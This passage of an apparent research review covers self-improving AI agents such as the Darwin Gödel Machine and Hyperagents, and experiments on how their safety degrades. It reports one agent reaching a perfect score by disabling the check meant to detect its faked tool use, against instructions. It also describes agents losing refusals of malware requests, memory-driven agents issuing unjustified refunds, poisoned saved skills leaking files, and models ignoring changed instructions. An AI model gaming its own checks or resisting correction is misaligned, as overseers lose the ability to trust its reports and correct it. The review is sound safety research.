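The rest of the argument is about safe behaviour that has become rare. If a certain kind of text has a probability of $1/N$, there is about a 37% chance that none of the $N$ samples will contain it. Training then does nothing to preserve it. Wang and colleagues assume that its probability therefore tends to shrink, which makes it more likely to be missing again in the next round. For instance, an agent that hardly ever gets a dangerous request would hardly ever practise refusing one, and might lose the ability.

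This does not prove impossibility. The inequality rules out a gain in information about the standard, but it does not require a loss. Behaviour can also improve without new information from outside. Suppose the agents start with an accurate filter for unsafe text but still write some. If they train only on text that passes the filter, their behaviour can become safer in every round. The argument also assumes that rare behaviour becomes rarer, which depends on the agents training only on fresh samples. They could also keep some of their original safety examples and train on those each time. Li and colleagues report a related result, in which a small language model trained repeatedly on generated text predicted text better when 10% of the original data was kept in the training set.

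The measure also counts some harmless changes as losses of safety. Suppose $\pi^*$ is spread evenly over 100 safe replies, and the agents come to use one of them half the time and the other 99 equally often the rest of the time. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.64, although every reply is still safe. Wang and colleagues' formal conclusion is more cautious than their abstract. They conclude that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward" a loss of safety in systems where parts of the safe set have already become rare. Their theory describes agents that retrain their weights, and does not directly cover agents that change only their memory or tools.

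Their evidence from Moltbook is weaker still. They treat it as a closed system, but people set up the agents there and can tell them what to post. The evidence consists of selected conversations, and they did not measure how the same agents behaved before joining. In one conversation, agents elaborate a mock religion called Crustafarianism, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a collective hallucination, though it could equally be a joke. In another, an agent publishes what looks like a secret access key. Wang and colleagues describe the replies as collusion, but some warned others not to use the key and sensibly recommended replacing it. They also draw on thermodynamics to attribute the loss of safety to rising entropy, but one of their main examples is an agent that keeps posting the same reply, and repetition has low entropy.

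An isolated system cannot learn anything about human standards that is not already implicit in its initial state. If its developers got something wrong, or people later change their minds, it has no way of knowing, however much it improves in other respects. This matters little in a short run, because the developers can correct the system before the next one, but they may never get that chance in an indefinite run without supervision.

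### Open-ended systems as safety tools

Some researchers think open-endedness could make AI safer. Hughes and colleagues consider it essential for any AI that generally surpasses humans. If they are right, AI will have to be open-ended to solve safety problems that people have failed to solve. Open-endedness could also help make models more robust. Developers can train a model to pass any fixed set of tests, but the tests are then poor evidence of how it will handle an attack nobody has thought of yet. An open-ended search can keep generating new attacks, which developers can use to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

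Sheth and colleagues accept much of this, and suggest using open-ended AI to test other models and to automate research into how models work internally. They also say that groups of agents may learn to cooperate without outside control in some settings, but that nobody can count on this everywhere, and that the same processes can spread bad behaviour when incentives change. Another objection is that restrictions could suppress the creativity that makes such systems useful. To illustrate this dilemma, Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies that want to develop a new technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, and risks discovering new weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists may work on and tell each other, and it probably makes much less progress.

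The case for open-ended safety tools is strongest when the tools can work in short, supervised runs. For example, a search for new ways to attack a chatbot can run for an afternoon in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with a researcher reading everything it finds.

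## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code

In 2025, researchers from the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI let a programming agent rewrite its own code for about two weeks inside a sandbox. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that the best resulting agent solved two and a half times as many test problems as the original. Nobody approved the changes before they took effect. But the designers set the length of the run in advance and kept several parts of the system out of the agents' reach.

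### From proof to testing

In 1966, I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once machines could design more capable successors (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*). Early attempts to build self-improving programs needed close human attention. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, edited its own problem-solving rules but relied heavily on its user to judge the results and remove rules that led nowhere.

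In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of that survey, proposed a machine that would need no such judge. The *Gödel machine*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, has an objective, and part of its program constantly searches for proofs. If it finds a proof that a change to its own code would increase its expected utility, it makes the change permanently. The machine may even rewrite its proof search in this way, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains.

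A Gödel machine would change itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. However, its proofs would cover only the utility that its designers wrote down, in a world that matches their formal description. If they wrote down the wrong utility, the machine could prove that a harmful change was an improvement.

In practice, nobody can produce such proofs for a modern AI system. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a programming agent, which sounds useful but may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore makes the change first and then tests the new agent on a benchmark, a standard set of problems. This is a much weaker guarantee than a proof, since a test gives little evidence about situations it does not include. However, the DGM keeps its earlier versions, so a bad change wastes some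 time and money without ruining the system.

### How the loop works

The DGM keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. This agent is the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a command line and an editing tool that can only view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent.

The first step is to choose a parent from the archive. If agent $i$ has solved a share $\alpha_i$ of its test problems and already has $n_i$ children that can still edit code, its chance of selection is proportional to

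$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few working children. For example, a childless agent with a score of 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent with a score of 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Weak agents therefore always keep some chance of becoming parents.

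In the experiments, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnosed the parent's failures, although Zhang and colleagues describe this step as the parent analysing its own test logs. The model received the parent's code, the log of a failed attempt at a problem, and the hidden tests for that problem. It then proposed one general improvement, written as a request to a software engineer. Answers could have leaked from the hidden tests into the new agents' code, but the team inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

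The parent then implements the request in its own code, which creates a child. On SWE-bench, one of the two benchmarks, testing happens in stages. Every child attempts 10 problems, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 problems and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts 140 more, for a total of 200. The stages save money, since testing one agent on 60 problems cost about $350. They also give the best agents more precise scores. For an agent that solves half of all problems, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with 10 problems, 6.5 with 60 and 3.5 with 200.

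Finally, the child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, whether or not it outperforms its parent. Only 51% of the new agents on SWE-bench passed this check. The other self-modifications left agents unable to continue the process, but the system could discard those agents because the archive and the tests sat outside the agents' code.

### What the run produced

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 iterations, which took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might make the same sort of improvements. For instance, the agents learned to view parts of a file and replace specific text. They also learned to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the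 best.

Some of the measured gain probably came from luck in the selection. On the Polyglot problems that the system used to choose agents, the score rose by 24 percentage points, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose by only 16.5 points. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce this kind of gap, and it may have somewhat inflated the SWE-bench result too. Still, the best SWE-bench agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the original agent's score, so much of the improvement was real.

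The scores themselves are now history. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, reported in November 2025 that an agent of about 100 lines of code solved 74.2% of the same benchmark with a newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, and no self-modification at all. The comparisons within the DGM experiment are of more lasting interest:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
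| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing the archive hurt the system most, because one poor change then made all later progress harder. Letting improved agents make the next changes also seems to have helped, but the evidence is less clear. Zhang and colleagues gave each version the same number of iterations, but the full system cost about twice as much to run as the versions without self-improvement or without an archive.

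The archive also let the system benefit from changes that initially made things worse. At iterations 4 and 56, a new agent in the line leading to the best agent scored lower than its parent, but its descendants later beat every earlier agent. A rule that rejected any drop in performance would have cut off this line. In a sandbox, tolerating such a drop wastes some computation. If an agent is already doing real work when it modifies itself, its users have to use the worse version until a better one appears, if one ever does.

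### What the designers kept closed

The agents could change their own Python code, including their tools, instructions and way of working, but not the weights of the language model. Zhang and colleagues imagined future versions that rewrite their own training programs, but considered this too expensive and complicated for the experiment. The agents also could not change how the system chose parents, tested children or maintained the archive. The only aim was to do better on programming benchmarks.

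All the agents ran in sandboxes with limited network access, and each execution had a strict time limit. That limit stops a program that hangs, but not a loop that keeps starting new programs. The loop stopped because it had a fixed number of iterations, so the run was long but not indefinite.

Zhang and colleagues say that they actively monitored the agents' performance and code changes, but that the system evaluated each change without human intervention, so people watched the process but did not approve or reject changes. The archive recorded which agent produced which change, so the team could trace any feature back to its origin. A person could realistically read every change at fewer than six new agents a day, but this would be much harder at thousands a day.

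### A perfect score without a solution

Zhang and colleagues state that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but an experiment in their appendix makes this less reassuring. In long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote as though it had used a tool and seen the result when it had not used the tool. The team ran the DGM for 150 iterations with a new score that rewarded agents for eliminating this problem.

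One agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another achieved a perfect score after only two modifications by changing its code so that the test could not detect the problem, which it had not solved. The team had told it not to change that part of the code.

This is reward hacking, and it is compatible with the team's statement. Nothing left the sandbox, and we need not assume malice, since a search for high scores will find this kind of shortcut if one exists. But an agent that disables a check on its own behaviour, even by accident, would be a serious problem in an unsupervised run. A system that selected the agent with the highest score would have kept this one.

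The team had hidden the detection program from them, and found that cheating was more common when the agents could see it. The agents could still cheat because the program relied on records that their own code produced. The cheating was visible in the record of code changes but not in the score.

The statement about harmful behaviour also covers only the behaviour the team looked for. The main experiments scored the agents' programming ability but, unlike other experiments, did not measure their safety before and after self-modification.

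### Choosing parents by their descendants

The DGM assumes that an agent with a higher score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the scores that guided the DGM's search with the best results each agent's descendants later achieved. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench problems and 0.38 on Polyglot.

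Their system instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants, a group biologists call a clade, and calculates the share of tests passed. If an agent passed 4 of 10 tests and its descendants passed 26 of 40, its estimate is 30 of 50, or 60%. This measure correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, after the team excluded the test results most directly tied to the outcome being predicted.

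With the same starting agent and models, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% on the 60 problems and the DGM reached 53.3%. That difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. The difference in computation is more convincing, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor hours and the DGM using 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with perfect knowledge of how well each agent's descendants will do could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters and that every test can be repeated under the same conditions. These assumptions are reasonable in a sandbox, but neither holds for an agent acting in the world, where harm done along the way counts and nobody can reset the conditions. Their system doesn't rely on immediate scores as the DGM does, but it keeps the fixed weights, the sandbox and a limited number of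 tests.

### Self-modification during the job

The DGM rewrites its agents before anyone uses them, whereas Xia and colleagues' Live-SWE-agent modifies itself while it works on a problem. It starts with only a command line and can write new tools as small programs, such as one that makes an unusual file format readable. After every step, it receives a message prompting it to consider whether a new tool would help. This increased the score on SWE-bench from 74.2% to 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, and from 70.6% to 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

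Here, no benchmark checks a new tool before the agent relies on it, and the agent has no archive of earlier versions to fall back on. Other limits are tighter. The model's weights and the agent's basic loop stay the same, and each problem is limited to 250 steps and $3, which leaves little time for changes to build up. An agent that kept its tools between jobs would lose some of that protection, because a faulty tool could affect all its later work.

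### Hyperagents: changing the method of improvement

In the DGM, the diagnosis step always follows instructions that humans wrote for programming tasks. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, removes this restriction. A *hyperagent* is a single program with one part that performs tasks and another that modifies the program, including the modifying part itself. Its initial instruction for self-modification is just to change any part of the code.

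This allowed the system to work outside programming. One task was to predict whether conferences had accepted or rejected research papers. After 100 iterations, the hyperagents' median accuracy on new papers was 71%, while the original DGM scored zero. A DGM that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, which was not statistically significantly different from the hyperagents' score. The starting score of zero is also misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format.

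The agents also improved how they modified themselves, adding records of past performance and notes on what had worked and what to try next. In one case, an agent reviewing papers accepted 99% of them and was only 49% accurate. After the system detected and corrected this imbalance, accuracy rose to 63%. It could do this without a person reviewing its work because the training data contained real human decisions to compare with its own. It had no such reference for qualities the data did not measure, such as safety.

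To test whether these methods were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues transferred them to a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They kept the part that makes modifications unchanged and gave it 50 iterations to produce a good grader. The transferred version achieved a median score of 63%, while the original version scored zero. Transferring only the part that makes modifications worked almost as well, at 62%. This is good evidence that the system had learned something general about improving agents. But the advantage shrank when both versions could keep modifying themselves for 200 iterations. The transferred version then reached 64% and the original 61%, which was not a significant difference.

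Hyperagents kept most of the DGM's safeguards. The agents ran in sandboxes with time limits and no general internet access, under human oversight and with complete logs. The model's weights, the test problems, the scoring and the number of iterations were fixed. The team also experimented with letting agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score across two tasks rose from 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.53 for a human-designed rule, but none of these differences was significant. Dream-RSI, another 2026 system, described in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, instead improves the search strategy and leaves the programming agent unchanged.

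Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not yet demonstrate unlimited or accelerating improvement. Progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the problems and scoring never changed. They suggest letting future systems modify more of themselves, including the way they are evaluated, but say they kept the evaluation fixed partly to stop agents from gaming it. If a fixed evaluation limits progress, developers who want longer runs will have a reason to give up one of their main protections against reward hacking.

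## Experiments on safety before and after agents change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of self-improving systems before and after they changed, which the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments did not do. The researchers took published methods for making models and agents better at ordinary tasks, and tested the resulting systems with harmful requests and risky situations. Safety declined in nearly all of the comparisons. Shao and colleagues call this *misevolution*, meaning self-improvement that deviates in unintended ways and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

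### The update loop

They describe an agent by four parts that can change, $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$: the language model, the memory, the tools and the workflow, meaning the sequence of steps that turns a request into an answer. On task $i$ the agent produces a trajectory $\tau_i$, a record of the situations it met and the actions it took. It then receives feedback $r_i$, either from the environment or from its own assessment, and an update rule $f$ produces the next version:

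$$\theta_{i+1} = f(\theta_i, \tau_i, r_i).$$

The designer tries to choose the $f$ that maximizes the total utility, $\sum_i u(\tau_i, r_i)$. Since $u$ usually measures only task performance, an update that raises scores counts as a success even if it also weakens refusals. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "selective amplification".

Each experiment changed one of the four parts. The runs were short, each stopping at a preset limit of at most 200 training steps, three rounds of memory building, 100 simulated conversations or 20 workflow revisions. The updates took effect without human approval, and the researchers examined the results at intervals or at the end.

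### Weights: models that set their own exercises

In a method called Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between inventing programming problems and solving them. The system checks the answers by running the code, and reinforcement learning rewards correct solutions and problems of a useful difficulty. Shao and colleagues tested four published models before and after this training:

| Model | HarmBench: safe responses | SALAD-Bench: safe responses | Malware requests refused |
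|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion weights | 64.0% → 59.5% | 75.4% → 69.2% | not tested |
| General, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 78.2% → 70.8% | not tested |
| Coding, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, so the smallest drop in its column is only 18 requests and could be due to chance. SALAD-Bench has over 21,000, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drops there. But these models weren't very safe to begin with, so the experiment can't show how a model with thorough safety training would fare.

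The team also ran the training themselves for 200 steps on two of the smaller models and measured safety every 10 steps. Safety declined gradually, so regular testing could have caught the problem early.

The training problems were harmless programming exercises. To test whether self-training caused the decline in safety, Shao and colleagues collected the correct solutions and used them for ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. This reduced safety more than self-training did. The 7-billion-parameter coding model gave safe responses to 70.5% of HarmBench requests at the start, 63.5% after self-training and 52.25% after ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore reduce safety too, but a system that keeps training itself while in use gives people less opportunity to choose the data or test each new version.

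SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, practises on tasks that an automatic tutor makes progressively harder. After this training, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on 140 test cases, and from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites. It now carried out harmful instructions, which it had explicitly refused before. In one case, it began adding a horrific picture to an ordinary video to startle viewers. Greater skill does not explain why it stopped refusing, but it may explain some of the increase in unsafe actions, because an agent that can finish more tasks can also finish more harmful ones. SEAgent's success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%.

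### Memory: old successes as a guide to new requests

SE-Agent, a programming agent, summarises the strategies that worked on past problems and reads the summaries before attempting new ones. Shao and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 50 SWE-bench problems, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B with fixed weights. The share of problems it solved rose from 46% to 60%. They then gave it 160 requests to write malicious software. It refused 99.4% of them without the memory and 54.4% with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers with the memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

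The two tests differed in their prompts as well as in the agent's memory. The first prompt only told the model that it was a helpful coding assistant, while the second repeatedly encouraged it to use past experience to complete the current task. An agent with the second prompt and an empty memory might also have refused less often, but the team did not report testing one.

An agent can also misjudge what its users want because of what it remembers. In another experiment with 40 test cases, an agent received records of three successful and three failed interactions, followed by a new request. In one customer-service case, refunds had received high satisfaction scores and explanations of company policy had received low ones. A customer then asked, "What is your exchange policy?", and the agent issued a refund. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested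 deep breathing. Claude Sonnet 4, asked by a user with a chest wound whether to go to hospital, told them to call emergency services, although such advice had received low scores.

Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the memory, and none were unsafe without it. Unsafe responses here include those that act against the interests of the customer or the company. However, Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, and the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The result shows that agents often follow a misleading memory, but the experiment did not measure how often they would acquire one.

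In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent. An evaluator scored each reply, and the scores went into the agent's memory. Every 10 rounds, the team tested the agent on 10 requests. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a safety test at round 50 would have given no warning. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

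It is unclear how far the agent was responsible for this. The evaluator prompt in the appendix is for a different situation, the sale of a drone, and tells the evaluator to give a high score only if the seller lies about the product. If the refund simulation used similar instructions, the feedback encouraged bad behaviour from the start.

Using a language model as the judge is a smaller concern, because human judges disagreed with it on at most two of the 40 hand-written cases for any model.

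### Tools: insecure code that stays in the library

To test whether agents write and reuse tools safely, Shao and colleagues gave them 25 pairs of similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool that unpacks an archive, and then receive an archive designed to overwrite system files when unpacked. Eight models behaved unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% to 76% across models. In roughly half of these cases the tool was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool without necessary checks. In a separate demonstration, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients.

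There is no comparison with agents that write new code for the second task, so the 65.5% does not measure a loss of safety. Language models also write insecure code when they don't save tools for reuse, although a mistake in a saved tool can recur in later tasks.

The team also hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked six models to turn each project into a tool. The highest refusal rate was 7.28%, and GPT-4o refused only one sample. But the prompt made the malicious code easy to miss, because it told the models to read mainly the project's description and to use the code only for reference. The experiment also involved no gradual change, since an agent could accept malicious code in the first tool it downloaded.

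### Workflow: choosing among three answers

AFlow searches for a better sequence of model calls. Starting with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B, it revised the sequence 20 times to improve performance on programming problems. The best version generated three answers independently and selected one, which raised accuracy from 81.6% to 93.3%. However, the refusal rate for malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

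Shao and colleagues found that the selection step sometimes preferred a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. A preference for answers over refusals could explain much of the drop in refusals. If each of three attempts had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the system always chose an answer when it had one, it would refuse only when all three attempts did. If the attempts were independent, the chance of that would be $0.363^3$, or 4.8%, which is close to the observed 5.6%. This is only a rough estimate, because attempts at the same request are not independent, but it shows how a harmless-looking change can weaken safety without altering the model.

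### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. For weights, they trained the model further on 1,000 pairs of responses from a safety dataset. For memory, they told the agent that past experiences were "for reference only" and that it must decide for itself. For workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers.

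| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7-billion general model) | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Memory (programming agent) | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Memory (misleading records) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow | Malware requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

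The memory instruction did not reduce the agent's success on the 50 programming problems. For downloaded tools, a warning to check whether the project was safe raised the best model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. The team also proposed scanning new tools automatically before saving them, but did not test this.

These remedies depend on people noticing a problem and knowing where to intervene. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict which step of a future workflow will need a safety instruction. They recommend keeping a log of every self-modification and a tested way to return to an earlier version. Ren and colleagues say that changes to memory, tools and workflow are usually easier to reverse than changes to weights. But undoing a change may not undo its effects. If an agent has already written a tool based on a bad memory, deleting the memory leaves the tool in place.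 *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, recommends that anyone who claims a recovery say what it covers.

### Harmless memories and longer prompts

A longer prompt can affect a model's behaviour whatever it contains, so the loss of safety might have nothing to do with the memories. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents based on seven models build memories from harmless web and household tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. Success on harmful tasks rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On the web benchmark BrowserART, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

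In a follow-up in which the agents kept adding memories as they worked, the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length:

| Model, on BrowserART | No memories | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |

This is good evidence that the content mattered. Zhao and colleagues think that memories of completed tasks encourage agents to act when they should refuse. But on the household benchmark, they attributed between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe responses to memories that helped the agent format its output correctly, which let it complete tasks it had previously failed for technical reasons.

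The agents' success on harmful tasks rose early and stayed high, and safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. When the team added memories of refusing harmful requests, the agents became safer but also completed fewer harmless tasks, so learning from refusals can make an agent too cautious to be useful.

### Newer models and a contrary result

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on 11 newer models. Shao and several co-authors took part, so this was not an independent replication. With misleading memories, GPT-5.2's unsafe responses rose from 40% to 100% in sales and from 0% to 100% in customer service. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four areas. Each area had only 10 cases, but the contrast is large enough to show that susceptibility varies greatly between models. In sales,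 the ten models other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe responses in 40% to 80% of cases even without any memory, so memory explains only part of the problem there.

A safety reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but made no difference in customer service. It made the sales results worse for two other models. Warnings about downloaded code reduced the share of malicious projects that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 86% to 3%, but Kimi K2's share only fell from 88% to 87%.

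Liu and colleagues also report a case in which self-modification did not reduce safety. For 48 hours, they let agents read and post on Moltbook and edit their own instruction files. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents. The team then tested four models with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions, such as orders to reveal passwords. With an instruction file that one agent had edited, the number of successful attacks fell for every model:

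| Model | Original file | Edited file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

The likely reason is that many popular Moltbook posts discussed security. This was a small test of a single edited file, but it suggests that self-modification can make agents either safer or less safe. Agents may become more careful if they read a lot about security, and less careful if they remember only completed tasks.

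### Checking skills before an agent saves and reuses them

The most successful remedy so far addresses skills, the written procedures that an agent saves for later tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard method. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends that person's files too.

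To isolate this effect, the team deleted everything except the skill library after each task. Each of the 25 test sequences contained nine malicious tasks, nine related harmless ones, and three harmless ones in a new session at the end. The team tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Because an attacker wrote nearly half of the tasks, these figures show what can happen under attack rather than in normal use. All the agents used the same underlying model, MiniMax-M2.7.

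Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when it might reuse it. One model looks for unsafe steps, and another can delete or narrow them but can't add text. The system also records what happens when agents use a skill and retires skills that repeatedly lead to harm. In tests with OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while success on harmless tasks during the learning phase changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points. Success fell more in the new session because some deleted steps were useful. A second version, which tests repaired skills on harmless tasks before accepting them, reduced harm by 16 points and changed success by no more than 1.3 points.

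These checks do not need a human to review each skill, so they suit long unsupervised runs better than the earlier remedies. But they depend on the checking model recognising harm, and each of the 25 sequences has only 21 tasks, which is short compared with months of use.

### Goals that drift within one long context

An agent's behaviour can also change during a single run without any update to its weights, saved memory, tools or workflow, because its context keeps growing. *Technical Report* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, introduced a test for this, in which an agent manages a simulated investment fund. It might be told to maximise profit, while messages from other people urge it to reduce emissions instead. All the agents tested drifted from their assigned goal to some degree, and the drift was worse under pressure over long runs.

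Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measure drift at step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}}-B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}},$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in investments that serve the assigned goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in those that serve the competing one. Drift is 0 if all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 if none does. An agent with three quarters of its money in the right investments scores 0.25. Over 30 steps under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or very near zero.

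The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the record of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Replacing an agent's model during a long run may therefore not correct its behaviour if the new model is given the old record.

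The size of the effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients for treatment, most models recovered after taking over. Their assigned goal was to treat insured patients first, but they were under pressure to treat the sickest first. Resistance to drift is thus not always desirable, and Menon and colleagues warn that agents with very stable goals may also be harder to correct.

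To test one form of correction directly, the researchers let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its original instructions to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on as before. The version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. Anyone who changes a long-running agent's instructions should therefore check that its behaviour changes too.

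## Emergence World and Vending-Bench: agents left running in simulations

The experiments described so far tested agents at chosen moments, usually within a few hundred steps. Other researchers leave agents running in a simulation for thousands of steps and study what happens. In Emergence World, ten agents share a small town for about two weeks. In Vending-Bench, one agent runs a vending machine business, for a simulated year in the current version. The models' weights stay fixed in both, so an agent's behaviour can change only through changes in its memory, notes or surroundings.

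### A town with ten agents

Emergence World comes from Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town. Four towns each used one model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini). The fifth had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. The agents' jobs, rules and starting resources were the same in every town.

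The town has more than 40 places and matches New York's time and weather. Its agents can read the news and search the internet. Each agent has a job, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and can use over 120 tools. Many tools work only in a particular place, so an agent must go to the library to do research. Each agent has three kinds of memory: an automatic record of events, a diary, and a list of its relationships with other agents. Agents can also write new tools, which become available to everyone if the town approves them.

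Each agent constantly loses energy and dies if it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by persuading the others to vote for its achievements, asking for gifts, or stealing. Any agent can propose changing the town's constitution, transferring credits, or creating or removing an agent. A proposal passes if 70% of the agents support it, or seven out of ten, counting the proposer.

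The agents received the same written prohibitions in every world. Their instructions describe violence as criminal and theft as illegal, and the description of the arson tool calls its use an extreme criminal act. Akkil and colleagues say the rules also prohibited deception and hoarding, but the constitution, instructions and tool descriptions in their appendix prohibit neither, and elsewhere they classify deception as conduct that breaks no explicit rule.

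The platform logged every action. Other language models reviewed blog posts and new tools, but the agents acted without human approval. Each run ended after 15 days, or earlier if all the agents died. The paper calls these days "real-time" in one place and "simulated" in another. Since the town keeps New York time and one published log covers 17 consecutive dates, the run probably took about two weeks of real time.

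### Five different outcomes

Akkil and colleagues count successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes. In the table below, the crime total for the mixed world comes from their paper, and the totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds come from the company, as quoted by IFLScience. Gizmodo reported the numbers of proposals in the last three worlds.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
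|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals; 98% of 332 votes in favour |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683, still rising | 55–85% of votes in favour |
| Grok | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 | 10 proposals, 80% passed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes |
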